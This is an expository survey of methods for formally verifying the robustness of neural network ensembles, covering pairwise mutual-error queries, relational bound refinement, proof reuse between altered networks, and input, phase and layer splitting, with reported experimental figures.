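Amir and colleagues ran joint queries on pairs of networks on a large scale, but they used the answers to choose an ensemble's members, not to prove the ensemble robust. An engineer with ten trained networks can form 252 ensembles of five, and checking them all would require a separate set of five-member queries for each. The ten networks form only 45 pairs, and the result for a pair is useful for every ensemble that contains it.

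The method begins with agreement points, which are images that all the networks classify the same way. Amir and colleagues used only correctly classified ones. Two networks have a mutual error at an agreement point if both misclassify some input within ε of it, not necessarily as the same class. Their mutual error score is the share of agreement points at which this happens. A member's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual error score with the other members. If a member has a mutual error in 93 of its 800 pair queries, its uniqueness score is 1 − 93/800, or about 88.4%.

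The selection is a greedy search:

1. Start with any five of the ten networks.
2. Compute the members' uniqueness scores and find a member with a low one.
3. Look among the unused networks for the one that would score highest in its place, and swap the two if the newcomer's score is higher.
4. Repeat until no swap helps or time runs out.

Each swap reduces the total number of mutual errors, so the search eventually stops, but it may stop at an ensemble that isn't the best available.

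For MNIST, Amir and colleagues used 200 agreement points, all images of the digit 0, and six values of ε. An ensemble of five has 10 pairs, so it needs 10 × 200 × 6 = 12,000 pair queries. A pair of these members has only 60 ReLU neurons, and the verifier, Marabou, usually took a few seconds per query. About 1% of the pair queries in the MNIST experiments reached the two-hour limit, while 35% of the full five-member queries were unfinished after 24 hours.

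The totals for the first two ensembles follow from the published counts for their members. Each row covers 2,000 queries per ensemble.

| ε | First ensemble, mutual error | First ensemble, none exists | First ensemble, unfinished | Second ensemble, mutual error | Second ensemble, none exists | Second ensemble, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,986 | 0 | 1 | 1,999 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 1,801 | 1 | 47 | 1,953 | 0 |
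| 0.03 | 652 | 1,310 | 38 | 182 | 1,817 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1,199 | 712 | 89 | 465 | 1,535 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1,558 | 343 | 99 | 827 | 1,147 | 26 |
| 0.06 | 1,743 | 180 | 77 | 1,185 | 771 | 44 |

For the first ensemble alone, about 2.5% of the queries did not finish, nearly all of them at ε = 0.03 or more. The networks have the same design and differ only in the randomness of their training, yet the first five make mutual errors about twice as often as the second five.

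In the first ensemble, the second network had the lowest uniqueness score at five of the six values of ε, although it had the highest ordinary accuracy of the five networks, 96.55%. Amir and colleagues replaced it with the ninth network and, in a separate test, replaced the fifth network with the ninth. On 200 random test images of all digits, both new ensembles were robust on clearly more images than the original, including almost all those on which the original had been robust. According to the main text, ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. In a reverse experiment, they replaced the best-scoring members of the second ensemble with the fourth network from the first, and robustness fell.

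Amir and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and made two successive swaps. Each swap raised the ensemble's robust accuracy, except at ε = 0.04, where the first appeared to lower it because some queries did not finish. Two swaps in the wrong direction lowered it. But the improvement was limited to coats, the class that supplied the agreement points. They therefore advise choosing agreement points from all the classes in realistic proportions. In a talk about the work, they say that the method "(usually)" improves robustness at other points.

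The experiments don't show that the finer differences between uniqueness scores matter. At every ε, all five candidates to replace the second MNIST network scored higher than it did, so any of them might have improved the ensemble. A network also makes fewer mutual errors if it is more robust on its own. Queries on single networks could measure individual robustness with half as many neurons, but Amir and colleagues don't report how well an ensemble chosen on that alone would do.

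Attacks run faster than verification on large networks but can miss mutual errors. In 108,000 queries covering all 45 pairs in each of the two datasets, the verifier Marabou found mutual errors in 49,978, while the strongest of three attacks found them in 27,703. The missed errors make the attack's uniqueness scores too high. It gave the two MNIST ensembles average scores of 83.1% and 92.5%, compared with 55% and 77% from verification, though both methods rank the second ensemble higher. The methods disagree most clearly on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack found almost no difference between two ensembles and verification found a gap of two percentage points.

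### What the pair results could have proved

A majority vote of five fails near an image only if three members err at the same input, in which case all three pairs among them have mutual errors. An image is therefore in doubt only if at least three of its ten pair queries lack a proof. At ε = 0.02, the first ensemble had 199 queries without a proof, so at most 66 of the 200 images are in doubt, and the correct class would keep its majority around at least 134. The second ensemble had 47 such queries, so at most 15 images are in doubt, leaving at least 185. At ε = 0.03, the totals give no guarantee for the first ensemble, but they still guarantee a correct majority around at least 139 images for the second.

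These figures are calculated from the published totals and don't appear in the paper. They aren't certificates, because the pair queries tested only the runner-up class and a member might still have chosen a different wrong class. The images were also unusually easy, since all ten networks classified them correctly and 0 was the digit they recognised best. Still, queries that mostly took seconds might have been enough to prove a majority vote correct on many inputs.

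Amir and colleagues' ensembles average their members' outputs, however, and pair queries prove little about an average because one member's large margin can outweigh all the others. They met the same problem when designing their attacks. An ordinary attack on the composite network can succeed by fooling one member by a large margin, so they wrote a new objective that gives less weight to members the attack has already fooled.

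### Bounding several runs of one network together

A pair query with a complete verifier is exact but slow. Banerjee and Singh (2024) look for better linear bounds instead in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*. Their verifier, RACoon, deals mainly with universal attacks, in which an attacker chooses a single change δ and adds it to many images. The margin on each image is then a function of δ, so k images give the verifier k functions of the same unknown. An ensemble of k members also gives it k functions of one unknown, except that each function comes from a different network.

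Take two images. To show that no single δ makes the network misclassify both, the verifier needs to prove that at least one margin is positive at every δ. RACoon does this with a weighted average. If λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the weighted average of the margins is positive, the two margins can't both be negative. With linear lower bounds Lᵢ · δ + aᵢ and a limit of ε on each pixel, the lowest weighted average is

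λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ − ε‖λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂‖₁.

RobBoost uses the same formula, but the weights in an averaging ensemble are part of the deployed system, while here the verifier can choose any weights that make the proof work. If the two bounds are 0.2 − δ and 0.2 + 3δ for δ between −1 and 1, equal weights give 0.2 + δ, which can fall to −0.8. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 cancel δ and give 0.2. The best weights never give a worse result than the separate bounds, because the verifier can put all the weight on one image.

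RACoon also chooses the slopes of the ReLU bounds jointly. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) ≥ αx is a valid lower bound, but the best slope for one function alone may not be the best for the pair. Let the margins be 2·ReLU(x) − 0.5 and 0.9 − x, with x again between −1 and 1. For the first margin alone, α = 0 gives the best lower bound, −0.5. No weighting of −0.5 and 0.9 − x is positive everywhere, since both are negative at x = 1. With α = 1, the first margin's bound becomes 2x − 0.5, which is worse alone because it falls to −2.5. But weighting 2x − 0.5 by 1/3 and 0.9 − x by 2/3 gives a sum of about 0.43 at every x, so the two margins are never negative together.

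RACoon searches for the slopes and weights by gradient ascent. The search may miss the best values, but every permitted choice gives a sound bound. With more images, the number of possible combinations forces it to be selective:

1. It runs an ordinary verifier on each image and sets aside the images that this certifies.
2. It ranks the others by their lower bounds and keeps a few that came closest to a proof, generally no more than ten.
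3. It tunes the bounds jointly for every subset of those images up to a fixed size.
4. It gives all the linear bounds to a MILP solver, which looks for the single δ that could make the most images fail.

Twenty images have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, but RACoon has to tune only 175 if it keeps ten images and considers subsets of up to three. Three images with nine rival classes each also have 729 combinations of rivals, so RACoon selects among these greedily as well. The MILP stays small because it needs integer variables only for the outcomes, not for the ReLU neurons.

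Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on groups of 20 MNIST images or ten CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of images that each method proves the network will classify correctly under the worst single change, averaged over ten groups. The middle method computes each image's linear bounds separately and only then adds the constraint that all the images share one δ. IBP, COLT and DiffAI train networks for provable robustness, and PGD trains them against known attacks.

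| Data and training | ε | Separate bounds | Shared change added afterwards | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, IBP (small network) | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| MNIST, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBP (small network) | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI (large network) | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

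Over all 14 networks and settings for this property, adding the shared change afterwards raised the proved share by an average of 2.9 percentage points, and RACoon raised it by another 9.9. Joint tuning does not account for all of the second gain, because the middle method uses fixed slopes and would probably have improved if it had tuned them separately for each image. A smaller test, on one pair of images for each of four networks, better isolates the effect of joint tuning. Bounds with separately tuned slopes failed to rule out an attack common to both images, even after a linear program combined them, while jointly tuned bounds succeeded. For one MNIST network, the linear program raised the separately tuned bound from −0.2 to −0.05, still too low for a proof.

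RACoon took 2 to 12 seconds per group of images in these tests, while the separate bounds took less than 2. It is incomplete, and Banerjee and Singh say it doesn't scale to networks for larger datasets such as ImageNet. They suggest combining it with branch and bound to make it complete. Fukuda and colleagues have since applied branch and bound to related properties, using the dual form of the verification problem to estimate which split will improve the bound most.

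### From several runs to several networks

RACoon's weighted average does not require the linear bounds to come from the same network. If ensemble members receive the same image, their bounds have the same number of coefficients, whatever the members' architectures, so a verifier can tune the bounds' slopes and weights together. Banerjee and Singh name ensembles as a possible extension, and the slides by Banerjee and colleagues outline such an extension.

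The slides cover three kinds of system. The first is an ensemble whose decision should stay the same within ε of an input. The second is a classifier paired with a network that sets a threshold, and the correct class's score should stay above it. The third is a pair of networks, such as a model and its replacement, that should give nearly equal outputs. For properties with an "or", the slides propose RACoon's approach.

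The only evidence for tighter bounds is one experiment on an ensemble of three networks with ε = 3/255, trained for provable robustness by three different methods. A second set of results compares ensembles with their members:

| ε | First member | Second member | Third member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 56 |
| 3/255 | 43 | 43 | 44 | 43 |
| 4/255 | 41 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
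| 0.25/255 | 54 | 51 | 68 | 61 |
| 0.5/255 | 48 | 50 | 65 | 59 |
| 2/255 | 1 | 45 | 36 | 24 |

The ensemble scores below its best member in every row. The slides label these figures as accuracies but don't give the dataset, the aggregation rule or the verifier used for each column, so it is unclear whether the ensembles were less robust than their best members or only harder to verify. The slides also don't show how much the joint method improved on separate bounds for the same ensembles.

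The slides are undated and appear to describe unfinished work, and no paper on the multi-network method seems to have followed. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning research, lists five publications by Banerjee from 2025 and 2026, but none has a title about ensembles or verifying several networks jointly.

The slides also propose training the members so that their adversarial examples don't overlap. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this overlap, and if it exists, a joint bound can't prove that the members never err together. Amir and colleagues could only choose among existing networks, and at ε = 0.06 even the better of their two MNIST ensembles had mutual errors in 59% of its pair queries.

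## Whether work on one member helps with another

Members that make the same mistakes form a weak ensemble, but if they compute their answers in similar ways, a verifier might save time by reusing results from one member on the next. How much time it saves depends on what the members have in common. In some ensembles, the members share layers. In others, they have the same architecture, with weights that are either nearly equal or quite different. Every member also appears unchanged inside the composite network, so results about one member may shorten a joint query.

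### A common trunk

The members of an ensemble can share one set of layers, called the trunk, whose output goes to k separate heads that each produce class scores. Let T be the time needed to bound the trunk and H the time needed to bound one head. A verifier that treats the members as unrelated networks takes k(T + H). Bounding the trunk once and reusing the result takes T + kH, and this is sound because the trunk is the same function in every member. With five members, T = 8 and H = 2, the time falls from 50 to 18. The speedup is always less than a factor of k, and it comes close to k only if the heads are very small.

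The simplest thing the verifier can also pass from the trunk to the heads is a box, with one range for each of the trunk's outputs. A box is sound because it contains every output the trunk can produce, but it discards the relations between the outputs. For example, suppose the trunk takes a number x between 0 and 1 and produces u = x and v = 1 − x, and two heads have the margins u − 0.2 and v − 0.2. Since u + v is always 1, the average margin is 0.3 at every x. But the box also contains the impossible point u = v = 0, where the average margin is −0.2, so even a complete verifier that searches both heads jointly would fail to prove robustness from this box.

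A verifier can keep the relations by passing on either a zonotope or, for each output, a linear expression in x. DeepZ works forward from the input, so it can compute the trunk's zonotope once and reuse it for every head. α,β-CROWN saves less because it bounds each neuron by tracing a linear expression back to the input, so every neuron in a head needs its own pass through the trunk. It can still reuse the ranges of the trunk's neurons.

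A common trunk also makes the joint query smaller. If each of five members has 20 unstable neurons, 15 of them in the trunk, the composite network has 15 + 5 × 5 = 40 unstable neurons instead of 100. The maximum number of phase combinations falls from about 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1.1 × 10¹², and each split on a trunk neuron can tighten the bounds in all five heads.

The disadvantage of a shared trunk is that it makes the members less independent. If a small change to an image makes the trunk produce an output typical of another class, every head receives that output. Jonas and Evans, Amir and colleagues, and Kovács and colleagues all verified members without common layers, so their experiments don't show how much time a shared trunk would save or how much it would reduce robustness.

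### Templates for an altered network

Members with separate layers may still have similar weights. The best evidence on this case comes from networks that engineers altered after training, usually to make them smaller or faster. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) reuse templates from the original network to verify the altered one. Their tool, FANC, does this in four steps.

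1. It builds templates at layer k of the original network. To do this, it divides the image into patches, finds how far each patch can change before the proof fails, and stores the resulting box of neuron values.
2. It runs the unaltered image through the altered network up to layer k, then widens each template to include a small box around the result.
3. It checks that each widened template still leads to the correct class in the altered network's remaining layers, and discards any that doesn't.
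4. It uses the remaining templates to shorten new queries on the altered network.

The second step corrects for small shifts in the neurons' values. In the paper's example, a neuron computes 5x₁ − 5x₂, with x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4]. Its range is [−2, −1], and the template allows [−2, 1]. If an alteration changes the second weight to −6, the range becomes [−2.4, −1.3], which no longer fits the template. The image has x₁ = 0.05 and x₂ = 0.35, so the altered neuron's value is −1.85. Adding a box that extends 0.6 on each side of this value reduces the template's lower limit to −2.45, so the new range fits.

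The third step makes the method sound for any two networks of the same shape, but if the networks are very different, the widened templates fail the check or match few queries.

Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four networks with three number formats and several kinds of change to the image. The median speed-up over DeepZ was 1.55. The highest was 4.1, for brightness changes on a fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit floating-point weights. For networks with 10% to 90% of their weights pruned, the median was 1.48 and the highest was 2.8. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, verifying changes to three random pixels took 70.31 seconds per image with or without templates, but the same network with 16-bit integer weights had a speed-up of 1.75.

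These figures overstate how much one network's proof helps with another's. The reported speed-ups for quantized networks exclude the time spent building templates, and they compare FANC with a verifier that uses no templates. Because each image generates hundreds of queries, an engineer could have built new templates on the altered network and gained much of the same benefit. Transferring the old templates mainly saves the time needed to build new ones. All four networks were also trained to be provably robust to patches, the setting in which Das and colleagues later found templates most useful.

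FANC also gives no overall speed-up when every pixel may change by up to ε, because each image then produces too few queries for its templates to save more time than they take to create. Most of the experiments on neural ensembles use this kind of query.

### Case splits for an altered network

Complete verifiers spend much of their time on branch and bound. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the tree of splits from the original network and start the search on the altered network from that tree. Reusing the tree is sound whatever the weights are, because a neuron's two phases together still cover the whole region. The verifier must still compute a new bound for each leaf and split further wherever the bound is inconclusive.

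In their small example, the original proof has nine nodes, of which five are final cases. Starting from those five avoids computing bounds for the other four. In general, a tree with n final cases has 2n − 1 nodes, so reuse saves just under half of the bounds if the altered network needs the same tree. To save more, their tool, IVAN, removes splits that barely improved the bound on the original network and prioritises the more effective ones when it has to split again. This reduces the example to three bounds. For one hard MNIST query, it cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.54 seconds to 1.73.

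The table gives IVAN's speed-ups after two kinds of quantization and after random changes to every weight. A value below 1 means reuse slowed verification.

| Network | 16-bit integers | 8-bit integers | Weights changed by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
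| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The ten speed-ups for quantization have a geometric mean of about 2.2, slightly below the 2.4 in the abstract. Quantization to 8 bits alters the weights more than quantization to 16 bits, and the speed-up is smaller for every network. With random changes of 10% to the weights, reuse slowed verification for four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues explain that the old splits no longer suit the new network, so the verifier starts from a poor set of cases. They also note that changing every weight by even 2% alters a network more than quantization or pruning usually does.

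IVAN can also reuse splits of the input range. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, this made verification 9.5 times as fast after 16-bit quantization and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit quantization. Input splits may transfer more easily between ensemble members, because all members receive the same input and the splits don't refer to particular neurons. The members wouldn't need the same architecture. But reusing input splits would help only ensembles with few inputs.

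For changes confined to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees the transfer. Let L be the lowest margin that the verifier obtains with the old tree, let η be the greatest length of the vector of values entering the last layer, and let D be the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The old tree proves the property for both networks or for neither if

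D ≤ |L| / (√2 · η).

The √2 appears because a margin is the difference between two scores. If L = 0.5 and η = 10, D can be at most about 0.035.

Two one-layer heads on a common trunk differ in this way, but usually by far more than the limit. If a head has 1,000 weights and each changes by 0.01, D is about 0.32, nine times the limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the tree might still help when D exceeds the limit. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) earlier derived other sufficient conditions under which an engineer can reuse stored results and analyse only a small part of the changed network. They tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle.

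### Members trained from different random starts

A quantized copy is a poor choice of second member because it usually repeats the original's mistakes. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), a common way to create an ensemble is to train one architecture several times with different random seeds and have the models vote. A seed is the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. No published experiment seems to test whether proofs transfer between members trained this way, and Ugare, Singh and Misailovic write that transfer is "not possible between any two arbitrary networks".

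Partial results from one member will probably be hard to reuse on another, because matching neurons can be in different positions. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 30 neurons has about 2.7 × 10³² such orderings, and there is no reason to expect two members trained from different starts to end up with the same one. Neuron 4 in one member may respond to the same pen stroke as neuron 12 in another. A template that limits neuron 4, or a tree that splits on it, then applies to the wrong neuron in the second member.

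The weights are also likely to differ by much more than in IVAN's tests. If corresponding weights in two members were independent, with an average of zero and the same spread, they would typically differ by about 140% of the size of a typical weight, and reuse was already failing at 10%. The comparison is rough, because an engineer could first match the neurons by comparing their values on training images, which might remove some of the difference. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which is about confirming that someone trained a given model, uses the distance between two separately initialised models as its reference for a large difference.

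The members may also differ in what there is to prove. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, point out that two models can have similar accuracy but very different boundaries between classes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images for each, with a limit of five minutes per image. The networks' ordinary accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points.

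Two members one standard deviation above and below that average would have certificates for about 83 and 25 of the 100 images. At least 58 of the first member's proofs would then have no counterpart in the second, which is either not robust around those images or too hard to verify within the time limit. On MNIST, the networks with more certificates for the first 50 images also tended to have more for the other 50 (correlation of about 0.96 or higher). So the seeds seem to produce networks that are stronger or weaker overall, rather than networks that are equally robust but on different images.

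This evidence is indirect, since Le and Cao didn't reuse any proofs. They also used ordinary training, and training for provable robustness might make members more alike. The experiments in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* suggest that separately trained robust networks tend to be certified on the same easy inputs. Even then, proving the same fact about two networks may require different splits.

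An experiment along these lines would settle the question for a given architecture:

1. Train ten networks from different random starts on the same data. Make a quantized copy of each, and another copy with a little further training.
2. For each pair of networks, match the neurons in each layer by how closely their values agree on training images.
3. Verify one network of the pair, then verify the other around the same images in three ways: from scratch, with the first network's splits after matching, and with those splits assigned to randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.
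4. Compare the total times, including the time for matching and for queries that reach the limit.

The quantized copies should reproduce IVAN's gains, which would confirm that the set-up works. The random assignment is a control. If it saves as much time as the matched splits, the gain doesn't come from similarity between the members. A test of templates would need a different control, with new templates built directly on the second network, because templates can save time even without transfer.

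An engineer could make an ensemble by training several copies of one network a little further, each on different data. Their weights would remain closer than those of separately trained members, so proofs would probably transfer better between them. But the members would also be more likely to make the same errors, so an ensemble that is easy to verify because its members are similar may be hardly more robust than a single member.

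### From a member to the composite network

The verifier can reuse a member's results in the composite network even if the members are dissimilar, because the composite contains an exact copy of that member. If a neuron's value stays between −1 and 2 throughout a region when the member runs alone, it also stays within those bounds in the composite network over that region or any part of it.

Ordinary bound propagation on the composite network would find the same range, so reusing the member's range saves a little time but adds no precision. The benefit is larger if the engineer has used a slower method to tighten the member's ranges. If this fixes the phases of five more neurons in each of five members, the joint query has 25 fewer unstable neurons, and the maximum number of phase combinations falls by a factor of about 34 million. However, the reused ranges must hold for the whole region,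 and a range that the verifier found inside one branch, or by assuming that the member's output is wrong, may not.

Reusing conflicts is riskier for the same reason. An averaging ensemble can be wrong when the member is right, so a query about the ensemble can fail the refinement test of Elsaleh and colleagues even if it covers the same region as the query about the member.

The following case is a derivation, not a published result. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let two members have the margins

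m₁(x) = 1 − 1.5·ReLU(−x) and m₂(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x).

When the first member's neuron is inactive, x is at least 0 and m₁ is 1. The verifier therefore records "first neuron inactive" as a conflict in its search for an error by the first member. If it wrongly keeps this conflict for the averaging ensemble, it searches only negative values of x, where m₂ is 1 and the average margin, 1 + 0.75x, stays above 0.25. The verifier then certifies the ensemble, even though at x = 1 the margins are 1 and −3, which average −1, so the ensemble is wrong.

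Whether a conflict carries over depends on what the verifier used to prove it and on the aggregation rule. The entries in this table are also derivations, and they assume that the joint query covers the same region or part of it.

| Result from the member's query | When it is valid in the joint query |
|---|---|
| These phases can't occur together anywhere in the region | Always |
| The member can't err with these phases | For unanimity, always. For a majority, only in cases where this member errs |
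| The member's margin is at least c with these phases | Always, as a bound on that member's margin |

The first kind of result doesn't depend on the ensemble's output. For example, if one neuron is active only for x > 0.5 and another only for x < 0, they are never active together. A verifier that writes out its proofs could identify such conflicts by checking that neither the final argument nor any bound it relies on uses the output constraint.

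The second kind is valid for unanimity because any input that makes all the members choose the same wrong class is also a counterexample for this member. The conflict shows that no counterexample for this member has these phases. The same reasoning applies to a pair query that looks for a mutual error. In a majority vote, the wrong majority may not include this member, so the verifier has to add the condition that the conflict applies only if this member votes for a wrong class.

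For an average, the verifier can combine conflicts from all the members. If the average margin over a rival class is zero or negative, at least one member's margin over that class is too. So if each member has a conflict for that rival, the phases in those conflicts can't all occur together at an input where the ensemble prefers the rival. In the example, the second member can't misclassify an input when its neuron is inactive, so the combined conflict is "both neurons inactive", which is valid but rules out only x = 0.

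Keeping the bound is more useful than keeping the verdict. With the first neuron inactive, m₁ is at least 1, in the composite network as well. If the second member's margin could fall only to −0.5, the average would be at least 0.25, and the verifier could close the case without further splits. In the actual example, m₂ can fall to −3, so the stored bound correctly leaves the case open.

A verifier can also start the joint search from a member's tree of splits, since the cases still cover the whole region. Using every member's tree at once quickly becomes impractical, because five trees with ten final cases each can combine into as many as 100,000 cases. Starting from one member's tree gives only ten cases, but the verifier then has to split the other four members from scratch.

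## Whether dividing the problem makes large networks verifiable

Verifying members one at a time keeps each query from growing as members are added, but each member is still as large as before. This helps a lot when the members are small, as in the ensembles of Amir and colleagues, where many joint queries were unfinished after a day. It helps much less when each member has thousands of unstable neurons, because verifying even one network is NP-complete.

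Marabou ran out of memory on the convolutional ensembles of Kovács and colleagues. Each of their networks has at least 10,816 ReLU neurons, about 28 times as many as the largest query Marabou could handle in those experiments had.

Verifying an ensemble's members separately also reduces the memory needed at one time, but only to what the largest member requires. If five members need 20 GB each, a verifier with 24 GB can process them in turn, although it couldn't hold them all at once. If one member needs 30 GB, the verifier has to divide that member itself, by its inputs, its neurons' phases or its layers.

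### Splitting inputs and phases

Split-and-Conquer, which Wu and colleagues published in 2020, runs Marabou on many processors at once.

1. Divide the query into several parts, and give each part the same time limit.
2. If any part contains a counterexample, stop, because the property is false.
3. If a part runs out of time, divide it into N smaller parts and give each of them a longer limit.
4. If no parts remain, the property is true.

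The method is sound and complete if the solver is sound and complete and the parts cover the whole query. A run that times out contributes nothing to the proof, but Wu and colleagues show that with N-way splits, fewer than 1/N of the runs time out (less than a quarter for four-way splits) when the property is true and N is no larger than the initial number of parts. With four-way splits, these runs may still take more than a quarter of the total time, since they use their whole limit and others may finish early.

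When the parts run in parallel, how evenly the work is divided also matters. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces parts that take 150 and 160. Both need 310 seconds of computation, but with two processors the first split finishes in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

Adding processors can't keep up with exponential growth in the work. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, 1,000 processors can handle only about ten more unstable neurons than one processor in the same time. Each part still contains most of the network, so this kind of splitting helps little with a network that doesn't fit in memory.

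A verifier can also save time by examining the parts in a better order. Oliva, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts with the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It gives priority to parts that the verifier has already split many times, because their bounds involve less approximation, and to parts whose bounds are furthest below zero. In their small example, the first split gives bounds of −1.8 and −2. Ordinary branch and bound splits both parts and computes seven bounds in total. Oliva splits the part with the bound of −2 first, finds a real counterexample there and stops after computing five bounds.

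The ranking can mislead the search, so a second version of Oliva sometimes explores low-ranked parts early. On 690 problems with five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. It was most effective on false properties, because proving a property still requires verifying every part.

### Cutting along a neuron's boundary

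Halving one input's range at a time can fail even on a tiny network. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The network computes x + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger input and so never exceeds 1, but the verifier obtains an upper bound of 1.5 with the triangle relaxation.

Suppose the verifier keeps halving the range of x. After n halvings, its bound for the part nearest x = 1 is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The bound gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, because y − x can still be positive or negative in that part.

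A cut along the line y = x solves the problem immediately. The output is y on the side where the neuron is active and x on the side where it is inactive, and neither can exceed 1. The example is extreme, however, because the property leaves no margin for error. If the goal were only to prove that the output is at most 1.01, halving the range of x seven times would be enough.

Hjort and Rezine apply this idea to neurons in any layer. Bound propagation gives each unstable neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the inputs. The verifier chooses a neuron and divides the inputs into up to three parts:

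- where the lower bound is at least zero, the neuron is active,
- where the upper bound is at most zero, the neuron is inactive, and
- where zero lies between the two bounds, the neuron may still be unstable.

The verifier then changes the coordinate system so that the cut runs parallel to an axis, and repeats bound propagation on each part, keeping the ranges it has already proved. The linear programs for this step contain only the inputs and the earlier cuts, so they are usually much smaller than an encoding of the whole network.

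The method is sound because the parts cover the region, but it may never finish because of the third part. Hjort and Rezine tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions and have five inputs and 300 neurons each. The method needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, an established tool that halves one input at a time. It may save less time than this suggests, because each split also requires solving linear programs. These programs grow with the number of inputs, so a test with five inputs is weak evidence about networks that process images, which have many more.

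### Splitting a network by layer

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) reduces how much of a network the verifier has to hold in memory. The paper's tool, CoVeNN, cuts a network into blocks of consecutive layers and verifies one block at a time. For each block, it assumes that the inputs lie in one box and proves that the outputs lie in another. The second box is then the assumption for the next block.

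CoVeNN chooses the cuts automatically. It gives priority to cuts between layers, at points where few values pass from one block to the next. It also gives priority to late cuts and large blocks, because each cut loses some precision.

1. Starting from the input region, use an existing verifier to compute a box that contains every possible output of each block.
2. Check whether the last block satisfies the property for every value in its input box. If it does, the proof is complete.
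3. If it doesn't, return to the first block. Search for inputs that make its outputs as small or as large as possible, and record the range of values found for each neuron.
4. For the neurons with the widest ranges, guess a range between the one found by searching and the one already proved, and ask the verifier to prove the guess.
5. If the proof falls short, widen the guess by the amount of the shortfall.
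6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each later block except the last, then check the last block again. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

For example, suppose the verifier has proved that a neuron's value lies between −5 and 5, and the search finds values only between −2 and 2. CoVeNN guesses a range of −3 to 3. The verifier can't prove that the value is at least −3, but it does prove that the value is at least −4. If the same happens at the upper end, the next block can assume a range of −4 to 4 instead of −5 to 5.

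The method is sound if the underlying verifier is sound. For any input in the region, the first block's output lies in the first proved box, so the second block's output lies in the second, and so on up to the last block, whose output satisfies the property. A poor guess can slow verification but can't cause a false certificate, because CoVeNN uses only the ranges that the verifier has proved.

The method is incomplete and never reports a counterexample; it either proves the property or returns "unknown". Each box between blocks discards the relations between neurons, as does the box between a common trunk and its heads, so the analysis of the next block may have to cover combinations of values that never occur.

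### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 robustness properties each. Three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstruct it. For these, the property is that the reconstruction stays close to the original image. The other four are image classifiers built from residual blocks, groups of layers with a connection that bypasses some of them. CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier in these tests. The table gives the number of properties each tool proved.

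| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN | CoVeNN without refinement | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 residual blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 12 residual blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 residual blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
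| 36 residual blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

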